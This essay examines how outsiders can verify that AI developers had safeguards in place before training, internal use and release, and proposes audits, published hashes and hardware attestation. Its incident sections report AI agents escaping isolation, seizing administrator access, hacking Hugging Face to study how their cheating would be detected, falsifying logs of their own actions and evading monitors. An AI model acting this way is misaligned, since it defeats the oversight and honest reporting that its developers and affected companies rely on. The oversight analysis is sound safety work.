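Outside testers usually get a model near the end of its development. By then the company has been training it for months and its own staff may have used it for weeks, so it is too late to check safeguards before training or internal use, and only the check before release remains.

It is harder to check that safeguards were in place before training and internal use than before release, because neither begins with a public event. There may not even be a single start date, because a large developer runs many experiments at once and its staff can test any checkpoint saved during training.

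Companies run unreleased models without the safeguards they would have at release, often on purpose, because refusals and filters would hide what the model can do. So an outsider who learns that a safeguard was off can't conclude that the company broke a promise.

System cards and launch tests come after training and internal use, and some models never get them. The model that caused most of the damage in the best-known accident of 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it would never have had a system card. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either.

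### What OpenAI owes at the Critical level

OpenAI's strictest rule about training applies to Critical models. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI restated both conditions in September 2026.

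Under the rule Nolan quotes, once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This is a serious promise because stopping a large training run is expensive. But OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical and writes the standard it must meet to end the halt.

The rule also has a practical weakness. To find out whether a model is Critical, OpenAI has to let it try to hack with its refusals off. This test is dangerous if the model is Critical, so OpenAI needs strong isolation and monitoring before it knows whether the rule applies.

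### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. Some of their agents (copies of a model that work on a task with tools) began leaving each other messages on an internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

OpenAI described what followed in the technical report it had promised, which it published on 26 August. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. It took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke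 into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It linked the attack to its models on 20 July, after a new alert, and announced this on 21 July.

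In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the latest alert, but the public did not learn about the signs in May, June and early July until five weeks later. OpenAI called its July findings preliminary and may not yet have connected the earlier events. It was more candid in August, when *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) conceded that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report uses the milder "could have".

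Outsiders don't depend on OpenAI alone for information about the attack itself. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had already published its own account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. But the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and June, and of the finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, which Axios highlighted in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

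Even OpenAI had trouble keeping track of its models. It took about a week to notice that they had broken into another company. Its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the prototype's family by 23 July, but they then found another checkpoint from that family still running, which they shut down on 29 July. OpenAI can therefore offer only limited assurance that nothing else happened.

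### Whether the prototype was already Critical

On 25 July Nolan reported that several AI safety experts thought the models behind the attack had crossed the Critical threshold and that OpenAI should therefore have halted their development. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought the prototype met the threshold on a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report.

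Johnston also identified the weak point in the critics' case. The threshold's wording includes flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face included the most severe kinds, such as those giving an attacker deep control of an operating system.

That doubt affects only the first condition. The second doesn't mention severity, and OpenAI's description of the attack comes close to meeting it. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments". No human directed them to attack Hugging Face or told them how.

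On the published evidence, the critics have the better case. The best reply to them is that hundreds of agents did this together over several days, some with far more computing power than OpenAI's customers can use, and with the help of login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Perhaps no single agent could have done it. OpenAI has implied that it rated the prototype below Critical by calling Astra the first model it had designated Critical, but it did not explain the prototype's lower rating in its announcements about Astra.

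Even so, they haven't shown that OpenAI ignored its duty to halt. OpenAI says that on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. If the prototype was Critical, OpenAI halted its development five days after discovering what the prototype had done.

The stronger complaint is about the safeguards before that. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was rated High in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against such a model's own harmful actions during large-scale internal use, the same rule that was in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI was not running its monitors of models' reasoning on them. OpenAI could reply that a test isn't a deployment. If that is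 correct, the rule has a large gap, because the agents still attacked another company.

### Astra from August to its release

Astra was a different model, and OpenAI said throughout that it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The technical report added that on 19 July, another unreleased model from the same family as Astra had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal service. The August announcement had not mentioned this. OpenAI had trained that model differently from Astra in the later stages, so its behaviour is weak evidence about Astra's.

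The table combines OpenAI's announcements about Astra with those about its training pauses.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What outsiders could see | What rested on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Nothing at the time | Which runs stopped, and for how long |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra | The announcement and the wording of the threshold | The test results, and which work on Astra it was pausing |
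| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and admitted that monitoring had not covered all training and test runs with tools | The admission and a description of the new controls | That the new monitoring was running |
| 28 August | Restarted its large paused training run | Nothing until 1 September | The date, and the safeguards on the run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Selected test results | That the safeguards were sufficient |
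| 3 September | Released Astra | The model, its system card and some outside test results | Which safeguards had been in place during training and internal use |

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the first pause to late July. OpenAI's announcements give neither a start nor an end date, so the pause may have ended before or after OpenAI reached its finding on Astra.

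OpenAI's public statements leave it unclear what caused the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its new safeguards to journalists as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level. But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems. If the accident prompted the pause, then the pause shows, to OpenAI's credit, that it will stop training after something goes badly wrong, but not that the framework can stop training beforehand.

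OpenAI's admission of 18 August is the most credible item in the table because it was embarrassing. The company explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. That was sensible, but it left the July tests unmonitored. Under the new rules, automated detectors monitor every training or test run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After a serious alert, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

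OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company in a hurry would save a lot of computing power by monitoring less, and nobody outside the company would notice.

#### Whether OpenAI kept its rule for Astra

OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. On 7 August, it was pausing the activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August, some of Astra's training and tests met those requirements, but a significant number of other activities remained paused.

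OpenAI's response may have been enough, because the duty to halt begins when a model is Critical, and OpenAI announced that finding only on 1 September. Until then it was acting on a suspicion, as a careful company should. It also says it ran the work it continued under stricter controls.

The restart on 28 August is harder to assess because OpenAI did not set out a Critical standard, or say when it adopted one, in any of its announcements about Astra. It did write that new safety and security requirements were in place by that date. The run was for future versions of Astra, which OpenAI presumably expected to be stronger, and four days after restarting it OpenAI announced that Astra itself was Critical. If OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by 28 August, the duty to halt would have ended, and it would not matter that the restart came before the announcement. If it had not, it restarted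 the run just before a finding that would have required it to stop.

Two days before the restart, OpenAI said the run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. It may well have finished this work before restarting, but the public can't tell what it learned in those two days.

Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its safety overview on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, which were among those OpenAI was relying on to make training and internal use safe. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and overall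 Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol.

### Would the release safeguards have prevented the July attack?

On 1 September OpenAI also claimed, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It had given some of its evidence in the technical report:

- The filters on its products would have flagged the agents' answers in the hacking test as unsafe.
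- In a new test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside their task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software used in its products.
- A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the runs OpenAI checked.

The filter result is true but not very useful, because a filter that blocks hacking would also have blocked the hacking test, so OpenAI would have learned nothing about what its models could do.

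The hundredfold reduction is more impressive, but the July tests involved many agents. METR counted roughly 1,200 on the unauthorised message board. The same reduction would have left about 12, and one agent was enough to start the board. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's new test measured something slightly different, and OpenAI described some of its experiments as preliminary.

In July, OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards because it was testing hacking. That is a good reason to switch off refusals and filters, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning. Unlike a filter, a monitor can run during a hacking test without interfering with it.

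OpenAI now believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitors it used in its retrospective reviews specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the July records doesn't show how well it would catch something new. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and on 27 June they had let the test continue.

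METR's inquiry can't settle this. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside the inquiry's scope.

### The escape in September

OpenAI's new safeguards failed on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn reports that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had disclosed since announcing its improvements in August.

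The known harm was slight compared with July. The monitoring that OpenAI had promised was running and flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff should also have paused the run by hand long before it ended.

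OpenAI's statement about 28 August could still be true, because the new requirements could have been in place and still had a gap. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls. But an outsider who had taken the statement as proof that the safeguards were adequate would have been wrong.

OpenAI paused training again and said in a statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Because that condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence, nobody else can say whether OpenAI has met it.

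On 23 October OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company had built offline environments for training and testing, and used its strongest models to attack them. These models found new ways to escape from isolated machines and reach the internet. This determined search for weaknesses is more reassuring than a promise alone, but OpenAI had also red-teamed its research environments during the first pause. Reuters had reported the resumption of training by the next day, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

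OpenAI disclosed the September escape within five days. It had been slower to disclose an earlier incident in which agents used a German wiki as a message board. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the incident quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, and that it was working on a framework for disclosing such incidents. Condon reports that on the day OpenAI disclosed the September escape, it also announced that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites.

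Outsiders sometimes find evidence when a model reaches other people's systems. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's questions about this when Kahn's article appeared. This kind of detection works only after a model has got out, so it can't reveal that a company skipped its safeguards if no model got out.

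### Anthropic's incidents

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) recounts a similar gap at Anthropic, which disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring and filters used on public versions. Meta reported a comparable incident. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that models had also gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two of its external partners. Such partners run some of their evaluations with lowered safeguards.

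*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some advanced training, making it the second of the leading companies to reveal such a pause. In February, Anthropic had dropped its formal commitment to pause. The pause suggests that a company may stop without a binding promise, but outsiders had no published rule for judging whether Anthropic had stopped early enough or for long enough.

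### What outsiders can learn about internal use

At a briefing in Washington in September, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI argued that the public can't fully trust companies to report on the safety of their models. He said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that running them with cyber safeguards off was potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents, though Gioino notes that he did not point to a specific case. Chan also suspected that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they had used the model.

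Chan's last point matters most to anyone relying on system cards. A company may test a model with its product safeguards on and accurately report good results, yet have used the same model internally for months with fewer safeguards and more access to the company's own systems.

His complaint that safeguards were off needs qualifying, because companies must switch some of them off to measure what a model can do. It would be fairer to ask whether isolation and monitoring stayed on. In July, OpenAI had isolation in place, but it failed, and OpenAI had no monitoring.

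METR had tried to assess internal use before the attack. Its report on February and March 2026 judged that the risk of AI agents operating inside companies without their developers' control was small, according to a summary by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That may have been right at the time, but by late May OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, so such an assessment can go out of date within two or three months. METR plans to repeat it periodically.

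#### The outside inquiry into the July attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how its agents had behaved. This gave outsiders an unusually close look at a company's internal testing. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their unedited reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

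METR found that the models broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, because it might detect their cheating. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test. OpenAI's first explanation, in July, was that the models broke in to get those answers. The difference matters for preventing another incident because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

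However, OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry. The researchers looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs, so the researchers couldn't examine why staff had let the tests continue in June or whether the new safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR stated that nothing important to the conclusions had been removed except where noted.

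METR disclosed that, while drafting, its researchers considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. METR stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who needs a company's invitation faces this pressure.

METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. That access would have let them test OpenAI's claim about its release safeguards.

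Companies have good reasons not to hand over a dangerous prototype or their training data, but these are weak reasons to withhold when a training run started, stopped and resumed, or what monitored it. OpenAI has published the restart date of its largest run, with no obvious harm to itself.

Even with better access, the evidence would still be hard to read. The records from July were so long that METR's researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI tools, which they described as often unreliable. The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated.

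## Audits of compliance and the records they need

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company assessed the model when it had promised to, and whether the promised safeguards were running before training, internal use or release. METR's inquiry into the July attack, by contrast, reconstructed what OpenAI's models had done.

Testing a model cannot show whether its developer followed the rules. A model may do well on every test even though its developer broke a rule, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of evaluations three days late. A developer may also follow every rule and still release a dangerous model if the rules are weak. An auditor could look in the records of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to find out when it ruled on GPT-5.3-Codex, but no test of the model could have shown this.

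*Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with secure access to non-public information. The paper recommends that audits cover internal use, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as released products. An auditor limited to released products could check only whether safeguards were in place before release, not before training or internal use.

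### What an auditor would examine

Three records were enough to settle the argument over the fictional company with the cyberattack filter, but an auditor of a real company would need more.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Records to examine | How a single record could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| When the company knew the model had reached a threshold | Dated test results, drafts of the capability report, staff messages about them | The final report may carry a date weeks after staff knew |
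| When training continued | Logs of training jobs and the checkpoints they produced | Engineers may have restarted the run under another name |
| When staff first used the model | Logs of who loaded each checkpoint | Another team may have used a different system |
| Whether a safeguard was running | The history of its settings, plus the requests it blocked and the alerts it raised | The settings may describe a filter that never reached the servers |
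| Who approved the next step, and when | The sign-off body's reports and decisions | Someone may have written the approval afterwards |
| Which rule applied | Every version of the framework, with dates | The current text may be newer than the decision |

A company that wanted to deceive an auditor could forge any one of these records, but forging several that agree would be much harder. If a memo of 9 March describes a filter as working, but the first blocked request in the filter's log is dated 23 March, the auditor can ask the company to explain the discrepancy.

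The auditor would interview people at the company, partly to learn how it interprets terms such as "large-scale internal use". A log can show that 40 people used a model on a given day, but not whether the company regarded this as large-scale. An auditor learns more by choosing whom to interview than by meeting the people the company puts forward.

One weakness of interviews is that staff can be sincerely wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. The company had failed to notice the gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document for readers in computer security. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". If an auditor had asked during those eleven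 months whether the classifiers were fully in place, staff would presumably have said yes. An auditor who compared the settings with what the classifiers were screening would have had a better chance of finding the gap.

The records also have to last until the audit, so the company must decide to keep them before anyone asks for them. And it must protect them from its own models, because the agents in the July attack tried to falsify records of what they had done. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record a model's behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

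### Levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they found no breach after doing very different amounts of work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a scale to show this difference. AVERI is a nonprofit think tank launched in January 2026 and co-founded by Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI's purpose as working out how to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

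The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits of a system within a fixed period (AAL-1) to continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor (AAL-4). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers.

The level of an audit greatly affects how well it can establish whether safeguards were in place before training, internal use and release. At AAL-1, an auditor working for a fixed period can check the dates around one release reasonably well, but may miss a training run that starts the week after the audit ends. A company that selects the documents can also leave out any that reflect badly on it, so a dishonest company might pass as well as an honest one.

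Two further distinctions from older kinds of audit would be useful here. Accountants distinguish limited assurance, where they report only that nothing they saw suggested a statement was wrong, from reasonable assurance, where they give a positive opinion that it is right. Auditors of cloud companies' security distinguish a report on whether controls are well designed on a particular day from a report on whether the controls worked over several months. To show that a safeguard was in place before a gate, a company needs reasonable assurance and a report covering a period, because a report on a filter's design in June does not show that the filter was working at a launch in March.

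AVERI still has to show that such audits are practical. Fortune (2026) raised the problem of finding enough qualified auditors, and noted that some people read the European Union's rules as implying a need for independent auditors. Financial independence is another difficulty, because most people who know enough to audit a frontier developer have worked for one or want its business. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage presented their donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability. That is plausible, but an auditor that took such donations would need to disclose them.

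### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

The fullest series of outside reviews so far concerns Anthropic. METR wrote all of those described here, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For that review, Anthropic shared drafts of its argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR saw both the redacted and the unredacted versions. It acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

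The policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 made Risk Reports a regular obligation. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the first report's section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating it.

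Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal research tests and its own monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had received some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public version.

A lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed on 20 October and relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reliance on the report alone was a more serious limit, because a reviewer who reads only the company's account can find a bad argument in it but has little chance of finding a false date.

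METR has also tested safeguards inside companies. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring the agents its employees use. In October, METR published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. METR reports finding new vulnerabilities in both exercises. They are good evidence that the monitoring existed and was flawed during those weeks, but they don't establish when the companies switched it on.

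#### Employee-like access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced much deeper access for METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted public accountability for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would therefore let evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It also said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

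Six METR employees received access comparable to that of Anthropic's own staff and could publish without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace, and could still require some redactions. The absence of a veto improves on the terms of the lighter review. Evaluators working on the company's equipment still see only the systems the company connects to it, but six people with access to internal tools would be harder to mislead than a reviewer with a single document.

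Deep access also gives attackers a reason to target the evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A company could reasonably cite this risk when limiting what an auditor may take away, but it's a poor reason to stop an auditor from reading records on the premises.

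#### The November assessments

METR published two assessments of Anthropic on 5 November. Both were about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which matters because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to prepare each set of safeguards.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

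METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of its evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many tests had been growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

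Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that redactions had happened, and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

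Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be useful to every competitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them in order to get the report, and suggested that Congress should obtain the full version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Most of the evidence was indeed withheld, but the public now has the verdict of an organisation that did not choose the safeguards and had seen the data, which is much better than having only the company's.

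The second assessment is more useful for checking a company's statements. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

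The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But it omitted doubt about whether the acceleration had reached the policy's threshold of a factor of two, which readers needed to know. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public report thus understated the acceleration, and METR could show this only because it had both versions.

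METR's correction came twelve weeks after the August report, which is quick for an audit but a long time when a company's models are improving at twice the old rate. Neither assessment was a full compliance audit. METR examined whether Anthropic had judged a threshold correctly, but did not try to establish when each safeguard started working. The annual review of procedural commitments that Anthropic has promised would be closer to a compliance audit.

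#### A threshold met on expectation

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is a plausible cause, rather than, for example, more computing power.

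In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing and declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

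The rule covers both observation and expectation, so Anthropic's declaration triggers it either way. A company that acts on an expectation acts earlier than one that waits for proof, and a safety rule should encourage that. But the basis for the declaration affects when the threshold counts as crossed. If current models had already doubled the pace, an auditor could look for the crossing in the data and might place it in July. If the company only expected the doubling, the auditor would have to search forecasts and messages for when somebody there formed that expectation, and could easily arrive at November. A safeguard that was on time for the November date could be four months late for the July one.

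An auditor would also need the earlier text of any rule that changed during the audit period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since February. The update may well have been an improvement, but an auditor who read only the July version could not judge whether Anthropic met its obligations over the whole period.

### The White House Accord

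At the end of September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force.

By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

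The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors will presumably check them against. This could work well if the auditors spend January finding out which records exist and making sure nobody deletes them, but it would work badly if they helped write the standards and then judged whether the companies had met them.

It is also unclear whether these auditors will do compliance audits. Anthropic's October announcement described the pledge as a commitment to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", and presented its arrangement with METR alongside it. Under that wording, a company might satisfy the accord by hiring an organisation that tests its models but never looks at approval records. Once the companies name their auditors, the terms of the contracts will matter more than who the auditors are. Outsiders should check whether each contract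 lets the auditor see training logs and publish findings the company dislikes, and whether it covers the months before the auditor was hired.

### What a published hash can prove

A company could alter any of the records described so far before the auditor arrives. It can easily show that it hasn't by publishing a cryptographic hash of each record beforehand. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash, and trying files at random would take on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

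Suppose the fictional company uses this method on 17 March, the day before 500 customers get the preview of version 2. It takes three files: the model's weights (W), the filter's settings (S) and the test report (R). To each file it attaches a long random number and computes a hash:

- h₁ = H(W, r₁)
- h₂ = H(S, r₂)
- h₃ = H(R, r₃)

It then publishes h₁, h₂ and h₃ somewhere it can't backdate them, such as a public log that outsiders run and that only allows additions. It keeps the files and the random numbers secret. Without the random numbers, an outsider might guess the contents of a settings file, which is short, and check the guess against the hash.

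In June the company gives an auditor the settings, the report and their two random numbers. The auditor recomputes h₂ and h₃. If they match, the files existed in exactly this form by 17 March. The auditor can check h₁ on the company's premises without taking the weights away. Because the three hashes are separate, the company could show someone the test report without revealing anything else.

If the company was honest in March, the settings file shows that the filter was recording dangerous requests without blocking them. If the test report identifies the tested weights by their hash, the auditor can also see that the company tested version 1, not version 2. The auditor could then tell that the company's later statement that the safeguard was in place before release was false for the preview, and the company could not change either file without being detected.

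If the company was dishonest, it could have hashed a settings file with the filter set to block while its servers used a different file, and the hashes would still match in June.

| Claim | After the auditor checks the hashes | What else the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The files existed by 17 March | Proved | Nothing |
| Nobody has changed the test report since | Proved | Nothing |
| The test results are accurate | Unproved | Raw results, or a repeat of the tests on the same weights |
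| The filter was blocking requests on 18 March | Unproved | Records of blocked requests, or proof of what the servers ran |
| Customers received version 2 | Unproved | Proof linking their answers to the weights |
| Nobody used another copy earlier | Unproved | Access logs from every system that could have run one |

The last claim is the hardest to check. A published hash shows that a file existed by a certain date, which is the right kind of evidence for a safeguard, because a safeguard has to exist by the gate. For internal use, the auditor needs evidence that nobody ran the model before a certain date, and even better hashing can't provide that.

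A company could also cheat by publishing several hashes, each for a different account of events, and later revealing only the account that suits it. The remedy is to require exactly one labelled entry for each gate and make the company reveal the record behind every entry when an auditor asks.

Companies could do all of this with existing technology, starting with their next release. A server can hash even very large weights in minutes or hours. Companies would disclose almost nothing, since the hash reveals neither the weights nor the settings.

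### Attestation by secure hardware

To prove that a safeguard was running, the auditor needs evidence from the machine that ran it. Some processors can provide this through attestation. When the machine loads a program into a protected area, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor sends a new random number for the processor to include in the signed answer, so the company can't replay an old one. If the signature is valid and the hash matches the approved software, the auditor knows that this machine had loaded that software when it answered.

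For the fictional company, the approved software would include version 2 and the blocking filter, connected so that every request to the model had to pass through the filter. Signed statements from 18 March would then show that the attested servers were not running in recording mode. They would not cover servers outside the arrangement, such as those in the research department, where staff might have been using the model for weeks.

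Attestation can also make test results more believable. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and Beresford proposed loading a company's model and an auditor's test into the same protected area. Both parties receive a signed result tied to the exact model and test, without the auditor seeing the weights or the company seeing the questions. They built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had published. A signed result would address two of the unproved claims in the example, about which version the company tested and whether it reported the score correctly. It would not show whether the test was a good one.

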